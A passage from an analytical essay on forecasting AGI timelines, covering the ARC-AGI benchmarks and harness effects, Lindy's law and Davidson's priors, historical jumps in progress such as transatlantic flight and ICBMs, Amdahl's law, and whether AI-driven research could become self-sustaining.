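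Hassabis thinks existing methods have made some progress. Google's video generator, Veo, can produce 10 or 20 seconds of a realistic scene, which he takes as a sign that it has learned some intuitive physics, such as how liquids behave. He admits that the physics isn't completely accurate. A clip can look right and still show a falling glass landing in the wrong place, and a robot would need to know where the glass will land. Google plans to merge its video and language models, and if this works, the missing ability will have come from combining existing models.

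How much any of this delays AGI depends on how AGI is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical, and the AI Futures Project's automated coder does no physical work. A poor grasp of physics could hold back robots for decades without much delaying the automated coder.

### Generalising beyond the training data

The training distribution is the range of cases a system learned from. A system generalises beyond it when it handles a case that differs from all of them in some important way. This ability is harder to define than the others, because a large enough training set contains something similar to almost everything.

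The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs the best-known tests of this ability, thinks current models are still limited by their training data. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know a lot about it and its answers can be checked exactly. It finds this strange, because people can reason about things they know little about. A company can get around the limitation one field at a time by collecting data and building automatic checkers. If it did this for enough fields, its model might look general while still failing at anything new.

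Some striking evidence supports the other side. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits its GPT-5.6 Sol model with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. The model also beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after its training data ended. Genewein and colleagues list other recent AI results, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check. These proofs were new, so no model could have memorised them.

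The foundation could reply that both examples meet its conditions. Models have trained on a great deal of mathematics, and proofs can be checked. Slay the Spire 2 is a sequel, so a model could have learned plenty from discussions of the first game. Hassabis raised a further objection in January 2026, months before these proofs. He said that solving a conjecture was much easier than coming up with an important new one, and that current systems were nowhere near doing the second. Settling the argument would require a task that is unlike anything in the training data and has no automatic checker, but outsiders can't inspect what the companies trained on.

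### What happened to the ARC-AGI tests

The foundation's tests were meant to use tasks that no training set would contain. The computer scientist François Chollet introduced the first, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, which he considers the essence of intelligence.

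The puzzles remained hard for AI for five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of them by brute force, trying out combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models vastly larger over the same period barely helped. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models that answer without reasoning first still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

Scores rose after two new ideas appeared. One was test-time training, in which a program briefly retrains its model on the examples in the puzzle. This method reached 53.5% in the 2024 competition. The other was to have a language model write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, as OpenAI's o1 and o3 did. The critics were right that larger models alone would not be enough, but Kokotajlo was also right that researchers would soon find a way past the problem. ARC-AGI-1 required a breakthrough, but it came from people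 working on language models rather than a rival paradigm.

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combines several rules and took people about 300 seconds, up from 30 in the previous version. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24% under tight limits on computing power. *ARC Prize 2025* attributes much of the year's progress to refinement loops, in which a program proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and tries again. These loops need extra software and computation, but no new kind of model.

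Large commercial models also improved on both tests, and the foundation suspects that many of them had been trained on similar puzzles. A company can have a model invent millions of such puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3, which used ARC's colour numbering (3 for green, 6 for magenta) in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. This shows that Gemini's training data included ARC material, which is to be expected because thousands of people have discussed the puzzles online. How much of the model's score came from training on similar puzzles is still unknown from this evidence.

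ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with simple games in March 2026. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and gets no instructions, so it must discover the controls, rules and goal by experimenting. The score depends on how many moves the player makes compared with people. The foundation designed the games to require exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. People could solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. As late as May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models, respectively.

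Part of the problem was the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. OpenAI found that ARC's standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the game's history when it grew too long. The model kept brief notes but had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI changed two settings so that the harness kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. This is close to a clean test of the harness, because the model didn't change.

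In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features, both on games the foundation hasn't published. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, claim that Anthropic's older Opus 5 scored 99.95% with their harness, compared with its official score of 30.16%. If that is right, the harness matters even more than OpenAI's experiment suggests, but the developers were testing their own product.

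| Model | Standard harness | Harness with better memory or tools |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% (harness developers' own claim) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures come from different harnesses, and that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still an enormous increase for models released within a few months of each other.

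More computation during the games explains less than one might expect. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% on its low reasoning setting and 62.7% on its maximum, yet the maximum run cost less (about $26,000, compared with $38,000), apparently because more reasoning per move avoided a lot of wasted play. With the better memory, Astra scored at least 96.7% on every setting, even with reasoning turned off. So extra reasoning seems to help mainly when the model has to reconstruct information that is no longer in its memory.

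The rest of the increase, from 7.8% to 62.7%, must come from how OpenAI built and trained the newer model. OpenAI might have used more computation, a new method, or a lot of practice on similar games, and the scores don't show which. Forecasters therefore have no evidence that ARC-AGI-3 is a case of an undiscovered idea arriving on time. Software alone doesn't explain the improvement either, because the newer model did far better with the same software.

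Astra's play is still evidence about the abilities AI systems allegedly lack. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games the AI won. With the better memory, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It also wrote compact notes about each game's rules and used them to plan. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that these systems can't learn from a few attempts or can't model an unfamiliar environment.

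The result is weaker evidence about the other two abilities in their full form. Astra kept what it learned about each game in its notes and context window, and its weights didn't change, so continual learning in Hassabis's sense is still missing. The games are fully predictable and take place on a small grid, unlike physical situations such as spilled liquids and crowded rooms. They were new to Astra, but they share a format, and the foundation's suspicions about its earlier tests apply here too. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

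### Judging by the difficulty of the task

ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in six months, so a forecast based on what AI could do in March would have been badly wrong by September. Ege Erdil had warned against such forecasts in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). He thinks trends work well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but that for tasks it can't do at all, forecasters should consider how hard the task is in itself.

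Forecasters who reasoned from current abilities have a poor record. In 2013 the researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could only do tasks for which a programmer could write explicit rules, and within a decade deep learning had proved them wrong. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do didn't mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions. A list of the abilities AI lacks today could prove just as wrong, by overstating or understating what is still missing.

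Erdil starts instead from the human brain, which proves that a machine with the brain's resources can do everything people do. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so 10²⁴ operations should be enough to train an equivalent machine. The data a person takes in over a lifetime should also be enough. Developers can already provide this much computation and, for most tasks, this much data, but they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil argues that this algorithm must be well under 100 megabytes, because the human genome has to contain the instructions for it.

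Erdil then estimates how much computation finding the algorithm might take. Evolution found it, and physical limits suggest evolution can't have used more than about 10⁴⁵ operations. AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total by early 2025. Erdil assumes the discovery is equally likely at each further tenfold increase up to 10⁴⁵. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover three of the fifteen remaining tenfold steps, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more computation than a brain does.

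This is an explicit estimate of how much computation it might take to find an idea, which Moravec and Kurzweil never gave, but it is very rough. If developers had used only 10²⁶ operations, nineteen steps would remain and the chance would fall to about 16%. The result depends more on the assumption that every step is equally likely, which Erdil chose because there was no easy way to narrow the range. Unlike evolution, researchers don't search blindly, so they might need far less than 10⁴⁵ operations. They could also get stuck on a problem that more computing power doesn't help with.

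Genewein and colleagues give some support to the idea that progress follows computation and steady effort. They report that algorithmic efficiency has improved mostly through many small changes, with only a few breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But they also think the current paradigm might reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a speaker explaining Erdil's view counted perhaps three or four big new abilities over a decade in which computing power grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude. At that rate, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would add roughly one more.

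## Estimating how long an undiscovered idea will take

Erdil based his estimate on how much computation developers will have for the search. A forecaster can instead use only the dates of earlier advances. The calculation is short, but the result depends heavily on which advances she counts and how many more she thinks AGI requires.

### Lindy's law

Under Lindy's law, something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Applied to discoveries, this means that if the last comparable advance came a years ago, the chance of the next one within t years is t/(a + t). When t equals a, the chance is 50%, so the median wait is as long as the time already passed.

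Scott Alexander explained the reasoning in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, using the example of a geyser. Suppose a walker who knows nothing about geysers passes one that last erupted ten minutes ago. He has presumably arrived at a random moment between two eruptions, so the share of the gap that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If the last eruption was *a* minutes ago, the next will come within *t* minutes only if that share is at least *a*/(*a* + *t*), which has a probability of *t*/(*a* + *t*). The chance of an eruption within the next hour is therefore 60/70, or about 86%. If the geyser had last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance would be about one in 900 million.

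Alexander applied the law to AI in a second essay that month, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, to answer people who think AGI is too remote to worry about because language models can't reach it. The transformer was nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance was nine more years, with a 25% chance that it would take three or less. He dated modern deep learning to 2010, sixteen years earlier, so the median wait for another advance of that size was sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it would take about five or less. So even someone who thinks AGI needs such an idea should give that idea a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years, about as long as many believers in language models expect AGI to take.

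The arithmetic is right, but Alexander quotes only the early part of the forecast. The same formula gives a 25% chance of the next transformer-sized idea taking more than 27 years, and a 10% chance of it taking more than 81. The tail is so long that the average wait is infinite, as a commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out. Alexander's argument is good, but it works equally well against anyone who is sure that the missing idea is decades away and anyone who is sure that it isn't.

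The law also applies to the present trend. If rapid scaling began in 2019, as Alexander assumes in Astral Codex Ten, it had lasted seven years by 2026 and had a 2/9 chance, or 22%, of ending within another two. Alexander offers this estimate as a default for people who treat AI as a complete mystery. He thinks a forecaster who understands what drives the trend, such as data centre construction, should be able to improve on it.

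### Which advance to count from

Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the reasoning models of 2024. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs only one more idea of that size would start counting from 2024 and get a median wait of two years.

| Last comparable advance | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years | 83% |
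| Transformer (2017) | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 5 years 4 months | 16 years | 48 years | 38% |

To choose a row, a forecaster has to know how big the missing idea is, and nobody does. Continual learning might need a clever change to training or a completely different design. The landmarks are also debatable. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten noted that the transformer combined techniques that researchers had developed over two decades, including attention, which dates from 2014. Another was surprised that the list left out backpropagation, the method of adjusting a network's weights that made neural networks useful in the 1980s. The list contains only ideas that led to today's language models, so it omits methods that dominated machine learning for years before other methods overtook them.

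Lindy's law would also have given some poor forecasts. Alexander's list has nothing between multilayer networks in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. A commenter calculated that someone using the law in 2007 would have expected to wait another 40 years, but the wait was only three. In 2011, the same person would have expected the next advance in a year, but the transformer took six. Alexander replied that he was trying to estimate the typical gap between breakthroughs and would give more weight to recent ones. A rule that uses a single date will normally err in both directions, and two cases are too few to show whether it's right about half the time, as it should be.

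Another commenter defended the law with the example of a video game in which defeated enemies sometimes drop a rare item. A player who doesn't know how rare the item is should expect a longer wait the longer he has played without finding it. But a passenger who has waited 17 minutes for a bus that usually comes every 20 should expect it soon. Neither example fits AI very well, because ideas don't follow a timetable and forecasters know more than the player does. They have the dates of several earlier advances and can see that far more people are now looking.

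### A constant rate of discovery

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Suppose the hazard rate for transformer-sized ideas is constant, with one arriving every nine years on average. The chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−t/9), which is about 67% for ten years. The median wait is a little over six years, compared with nine under Lindy's law.

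Nine years after the transformer, both methods give a hazard rate of one in nine per year. Under Lindy's law the rate is 1/(a + t), so after another nine years without an advance it falls to one in eighteen, because the long wait suggests that such ideas are rarer than they seemed. The constant-rate forecaster keeps it at one in nine because she treats the rate as known. If she instead spreads her belief over many possible rates, using an exponential distribution with an average of one in nine, she gets Lindy's formula. Her rate came from a single gap that hasn't ended, so Lindy's 53% is easier to defend than her 67%.

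The constant rate is more useful when AGI needs several ideas. If it needs two advances of this size, the chance of getting both within ten years is about 31%, and for three it is about 10%. Hassabis thought AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs, and needing two instead of one cuts the chance by more than half. One commenter suggested assuming that AGI is 20 to 100 paradigms away. At one every nine years, even 20 would take about 180 years.

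These figures assume that ideas of the right size arrive in a single stream and that each one helps. If the two missing ideas belong to separate problems that researchers work on in parallel, and each problem takes nine years to solve on average, the chance of having both ideas within ten years rises to 45%. But an idea can be as important as the transformer and still solve the wrong problem. If only half of such ideas help with what is missing for AGI, a useful one arrives every 18 years on average, and the chance of getting one within ten years falls to 43%.

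A commenter on Astral Codex Ten calculated an average gap of about 14 years between all of Alexander's landmarks. This gives a 51% chance of another landmark within ten years, close to the 53% that Lindy's law gives for the transformer, but the agreement is mostly luck. The gaps range from two years to 43, so the average is a poor predictor of any single gap.

### Allowing for how hard the problem looked at the start

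Both methods take their rate from past successes. When nobody has yet succeeded at something, forecasters have only a record of failure. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, forecast AGI from such a record. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI still didn't exist.

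Davidson started from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success if all n previous attempts failed. If each year counts as an attempt, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance of AGI was 1/66 in 2021 and about 20% by the end of 2036. Lindy's law gives the same 20% for the 16 years after a 64-year wait.

He then rejected this answer, because the rule also implies that AI's founders had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Counting each month as an attempt, instead of each year, raises the ten-year chance to 99%, even though nothing about the research has changed. Because the rule's estimates were so much too high in 1956, they will still be too high after 64 years of failure.

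Davidson solved this by choosing a more sensible chance for the first year. He favoured 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, after looking at comparable efforts. He listed 11 major scientific and technological achievements that had taken a median of 75 years, but discounted them because the list contained only successes. He also considered well-known mathematical conjectures, of which about one in 170 is resolved each year. At that rate, a given conjecture has about a 6% chance of being resolved in ten years. Davidson thought this was the least relevant of his comparisons, but it shows how low the chance could be for a single hard problem.

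In the version of the model he mostly used, if the chance of success in the first year is 1/N and n years have passed without success, the chance of success in the next t years is t/(n + N − 1 + t). This is Lindy's formula with N − 1 extra years of failure added before the research began. If N is 300, the 64 actual years of failure count as 363, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to about 4%. The forecast is low mostly because of the starting assumption, so the failure to build AGI by 2020 changes it surprisingly little.

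Someone applying the model must also choose when serious attempts began. With a first-year chance of 1/100, Davidson got a 12% probability by 2036 when he counted from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain became affordable. He got 9% counting from 1956, and 0.2% counting from 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work. The 0.2% figure gives every year equal weight. It rose to 4% or 5% when he gave ancient years less weight because technology advanced so slowly then. With a first-year chance of 1/300, starting from 1956 instead of 2000 made little difference.

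His estimate depended more on how he defined an attempt. When he replaced calendar years with 1% increases in the total work that AI researchers had ever done, his central estimate rose from 4% to 8%. He assumed this total was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so a year of AI research contained more attempts than a year of typical research. Counting 1% increases in the computation used for the largest AI system gave 15%, because computation was growing faster still. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

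Counting people instead of years can shorten the estimated wait further. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued that if the number of people interested in AI's arrival keeps doubling, about half of everyone who ever asks when AGI will arrive will ask during the last doubling before it does. If interest grows at the 11% a year that Davidson assumed for research, the doubling time, and therefore the median wait, is six or seven years. But interest can also double during a boom that ends without AGI, as it may have before AI funding collapsed in the 1980s, so the argument needs some other reason to think that this boom is the last.

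Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes the model as a series of independent attempts, each with the same unknown chance of success. A commenter on the LessWrong copy called this useless because AGI has no clear "first trial" whose chance anyone could judge. AGI does lack a clear first trial, but Davidson didn't need one. A first-year chance of 1/300 is equivalent to a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which people can compare with the history of other ambitious projects.

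A more serious weakness, which Davidson acknowledged, is that the model ignores any evidence of how close researchers are. Restarting the 1/300 version at the end of 2026 would give a 2.6% chance of AGI in the following ten years, as though nothing since 2020 had been informative. Few people would now accept that forecast. The model suits a single missing idea better, since an unsolved problem may show no sign of progress until somebody solves it.

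Davidson also tried versions in which AGI requires several independent breakthroughs. With the chance of success in the first 100 years held at about 25%, requiring two breakthroughs slightly raised the chance of AGI by 2036, from 4.2% to 5.4%. Needing two breakthroughs makes early success less likely, so more of the fixed 25% falls in later years. The model also allows for the possibility that researchers have already made one of the two breakthroughs. Someone who knows that two remain, as in the 31% calculation, should assign a lower chance.

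### Combining the two possibilities

A forecaster who isn't sure whether AGI needs a new idea can estimate the chance of AGI in each case, then weight the two estimates by how likely each case is. In an illustrative example, she gives a 65% chance that current methods are enough, which matches the middle of Kokotajlo's range. If they are, she gives AGI an 80% chance within ten years. If they aren't, she assumes that AGI needs one transformer-sized idea, which has a 53% chance of arriving in that time under Lindy's law. The total is 0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.53, or about 70%.

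This assumes that AGI follows as soon as somebody has the idea. If turning the idea into a working system takes three years, the idea must arrive within seven years, and the chance that it arrives in time falls from 53% to 44%. The last column in the table assumes that AGI needs two such ideas, which arrive at a constant rate of one every nine years, and then the same three years of development.

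| Chance that current methods are enough | One idea, no delay | One idea, three-year delay | Two ideas, three-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 76% | 74% |
| 65% | 70% | 67% | 58% |
| 50% | 66% | 62% | 49% |
| 10% | 55% | 47% | 24% |

The first column of results changes less than one might expect. A forecaster who agreed with Marcus that AI almost certainly needs a new paradigm would still get 55%, because a single idea has a fair chance of arriving within ten years. On these assumptions, Alexander is right that needing a new paradigm doesn't by itself put AGI far away. But the same forecaster would get 24% if AI needed two ideas and there were a delay. People who argue about whether language models are enough may therefore be arguing about the less important number, unless they also say how many ideas they think are missing.

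The choice of reference class can also produce nonsense. If the missing idea is only as big as reasoning models, Lindy's law gives an 83% chance of finding it within ten years, higher than the 80% chance that current methods reach AGI in that time. AGI would then be more likely if it needed a discovery than if it didn't. The mistake is to treat the discovery as the only obstacle. Developers would still have to do much of the work they would have done if no discovery were needed, so the estimate should account for both the discovery and that work.

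### After somebody has the idea

Alexander makes two further claims in Astral Codex Ten that imply any delay would be short. He expects the leading companies to give a promising new paradigm enormous computing power almost at once. He also expects progress to resume where language models stopped, at the same speed.

His evidence for the first claim is that companies spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, which they wouldn't have to do again. But he also lists training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers as a landmark from 2022, so ChatGPT depended on a newer idea as well as on bigger computers. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten guessed that getting from the transformer to ChatGPT would have taken at least a couple of years even with today's computing power, because researchers often have to finish one experiment before they can design the next.

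Existing data centres may also be poorly suited to a new paradigm. Their chips are designed for the large matrix multiplications that transformers use, and a method that works more like the brain might need different hardware. It might also need data that nobody has collected, such as touch data from robots handling objects. Three years is therefore a reasonable allowance for development, and robots could take much longer.

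Progress at the old speed also requires continued funding. In Alexander's history of the airspeed record, engineers replaced propellers with jets and then with other engines as each type reached its limit. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because no government or company wanted to pay for the next type. A commenter predicted that if AI scaling stalled, an economic crash would cut investment in AI by orders of magnitude. Another replied that investors had waited when scaling seemed to stall in about 2024, but that a stall of several years would be more damaging. Investors have also funded alternatives to language models. One commenter counted four start-ups led by well-known researchers, including LeCun, that had each raised more than $1 billion, although others doubted that all four had abandoned language models.

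Money can't guarantee that a replacement will be ready. Alexander expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have. A commenter asked why, in that case, AI had gone 43 years after 1967 without a landmark. The best answer is that neural networks needed faster computers, and companies now have plenty of those. But the same commenter thought researchers could have adopted backpropagation at least a decade earlier, without faster machines. If so, a useful idea can go unused for years because nobody recognises its value.

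Alexander also says that companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving. This is hard to reconcile with his Lindy estimate, which assumes that people are already searching. If the main search begins only when scaling stalls in, say, 2029, the wait also starts then, which affects the ten-year forecast about as much as a three-year development delay would. Universities and smaller companies are already searching because they can't afford to compete on scale. But their early results may look unimpressive next to a mature language model. Another commenter expected that nobody outside universities would take an interest in the next paradigm until it matched GPT-2, a model from 2019.

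If Alexander is right about the computing power, though, progress might resume faster than before. Companies could run a much more efficient algorithm on data centres they had built for a less efficient one. The new algorithm could then overtake the best language models within months, and a forecaster who had extended the language models' trend would have predicted too late a date.

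## How steady progress can produce a sudden jump

A more efficient algorithm could put AI years ahead of its trend, but a jump can also happen without a new idea. A technology can improve steadily for years without affecting the result forecasters are watching, then change that result all at once.

### Aircraft without enough range

Until 1919 the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ship. Passenger liners had been gradually getting faster for about eighty years, and anyone extending that trend would have expected another slightly faster liner. That year two pilots, Alcock and Brown, flew across nonstop in a modified bomber. The flight took about 16 hours, averaging around four times the speed of the record-holding liner.

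*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains why aircraft had no effect on the record before then. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ships. But early aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet at a time, and a non-stop crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles. Aircraft became faster during the years it took to reach that range, so the record rose by all of that extra speed in a single day.

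The size of the jump depended on how long aircraft lacked the range to cross the ocean. Their speed rose from 30 miles per hour in 1903 to about 120 in 1919, which is two doublings, or roughly one every eight years. At that rate, aircraft with enough range in 1911 would have been only twice as fast as the liners. Aircraft speed may not have jumped at all in 1919, but the record for crossing the ocean did, because aircraft needed enough range as well as speed to set it.

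Reliability could play the same role in AI. Suppose a bank won't let software approve loans unsupervised until it makes fewer than one serious mistake in 10,000 decisions. Software that makes one in 1,000 doesn't qualify, however fast it is. If developers need ten years to make it reliable enough, the bank gets ten years of improvements in speed and cost at once. A forecaster could estimate the date of this jump by tracking the error rate, but would have no warning from tracking only how long a loan takes.

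### Missiles that overtook aircraft

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile. The shortest time for sending a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes, a factor of 35. Missiles, like aircraft, could not shorten this time until they had enough range to make the trip. But a forecaster could have calculated roughly how large the jump would be.

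A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on how fast it is going when the engines stop. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees with speed v travels a distance of R = v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its speed over the ground is v/√2, which equals √(gR/2). For a 1,600-mile crossing, that is about 8,000 miles per hour. Grace gives a similar figure for the shortest crossing, about 70% of the speed early missiles actually reached. Aircraft on the Moscow route averaged a little over 300 miles per hour, so any ballistic missile that could cross the ocean had to travel about 25 times as fast as an aircraft.

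By the same formula, a rocket with a range of 400 miles already has a ground speed of about 4,000 miles per hour. It doesn't affect the transatlantic record because it can't cross the ocean. Range grows with the square of speed, so doubling the rocket's speed would quadruple its range. A forecaster could have estimated the year rockets would be fast enough to cross the ocean by plotting their speeds and extending the line. Plotting only the fastest existing way to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic would have shown aircraft improving gradually until the day of the test.

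Grace adds that the jump wasn't inevitable. If rockets had improved no faster than aircraft, aircraft might have reached missile speeds first. The forecast is also easier to make in hindsight, because many technologies grow quickly from a low base and stall before they overtake anything.

When a faster-improving technology overtakes the leading one, the record starts rising more quickly, but overtaking alone doesn't cause a large jump. Suppose the leader improves by 5% a year, and a rival that is a thousandth as good doubles every year. The rival takes nearly 11 years to catch up, and until then it doesn't affect the record. When it passes the leader, it is only slightly ahead, and the record then starts doubling every year. For a large jump, something else has to keep the rival out of the record until it is far ahead, as range did for rockets.

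AI has overtaken people in parts of mathematics in much this way. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who was struck that models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving what he counts as a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. For most of that time, a list of the hardest problems ever solved would have included nothing by AI, though easier tests would have shown the models improving.

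### The last part of the job

If machines do a share f of a job instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job takes 1 − f of the original time, so it goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law. Automating half the job this way makes the whole job twice as fast, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast.

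Steady automation can therefore have very uneven effects. If the automated share grows by one percentage point a month, the first 50 months only double the speed. The nine months between 90% and 99% multiply it by ten. By the hundredth month, no unautomated work remains to limit the speed.

Real machines take some time to do their share, f, of a job. If they work s times as fast as people, the whole job gets done 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. Patel estimates that an AI system working ten times as fast as a person, without nights or weekends off, would do about 50 times as much work in a week.

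| Share of the job automated | Instant machines | Machines 50 times as fast | Machines 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 34 | 9.2 |
| 100% | no limit | 50 | 10 |

If machines are ten times as fast as people, automating the last 1% of the work makes little difference. Anyone who predicts a jump at full automation is therefore assuming that the machines are far faster than the people they replace.

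Suppose an AI research project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 60 writing code, 30 waiting for experiments to run and 10 deciding what to try. If coding were instant, the project would take 40 days, making it 2.5 times as fast. If decisions were instant too, it would take 30 days, and only faster or fewer experiments could shorten it further. The AI Futures Project includes this limit in its model, where better automated coding helps less and less as a company runs short of computing power for experiments. Lifland expects companies to partly avoid this limit by choosing research that needs fewer experiments.

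Nobody knows how well labour can replace experimental computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attempt to estimate this was inconclusive. It also lists data, training compute and human research taste as possible bottlenecks.

The share of tasks that AI takes part in is a poor guide to f. In September 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, pointed to a graph from Anthropic in which AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research and development tasks. Treating 90% as f would imply research at ten times the speed. But the same graph showed no tasks that AI had completed autonomously, so people still had to spend time on all of them. To estimate f, a forecaster needs to know how much of people's time AI has saved.

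### Chain reactions

Progress can also cause more progress. If each unit of progress causes k further units, and each of those causes k more, the total is 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on. When k is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. These are the same numbers as in the bottleneck arithmetic, but k, unlike f, can exceed 1, and the total has no limit once k reaches 1.

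A nuclear chain reaction works this way. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits, it releases energy and usually two or three more neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, while others escape or get absorbed without causing a split. Here k is the average number of new splits that each split causes. As a lump of uranium grows, its volume increases faster than its surface area, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes and k rises. The critical mass is the amount of uranium at which k reaches 1. It depends on the material's shape, density and surroundings.

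A little more uranium may be enough to raise k from 0.99 to 1.01. After a thousand generations, a reaction with a k of 0.99 has almost died out, while one with a k of 1.01 has grown about 21,000-fold.

Engineers can estimate the critical amount of fuel before they reach it. They place a steady source of neutrons in a reactor that is still below critical mass, and the feedback multiplies the number of neutrons by 1/(1 − k). As they add fuel, they plot one divided by the neutron count. This value falls towards zero as k approaches 1, so they can use the plot to make the estimate.

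### AI doing AI research

AI development becomes a similar loop when each model helps researchers build the next. The loop could be weak even if AI did all the research, because each improvement uses up some of the easier ideas. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports evidence of such a loop at Anthropic, but measuring its strength is harder than showing it exists.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines an equivalent of k for AI research. It is the boost that an improvement gives to later research, multiplied by the share that survives testing, review and training of the next system, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, improvements compound from one generation of models to the next, and below 1 their effects fade. A company can make faster progress by buying more computers without changing this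 number. The number can pass 1 without a visible change, because the acceleration is slow at first.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop was strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more staff or computing power. They measured AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By their figures, research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both roughly tripled every year, so a 1% increase in effort produced a 1% increase in efficiency. That in turn added about 0.065 points to the index. The loop would therefore sustain itself if each extra point made research about 15% more productive.

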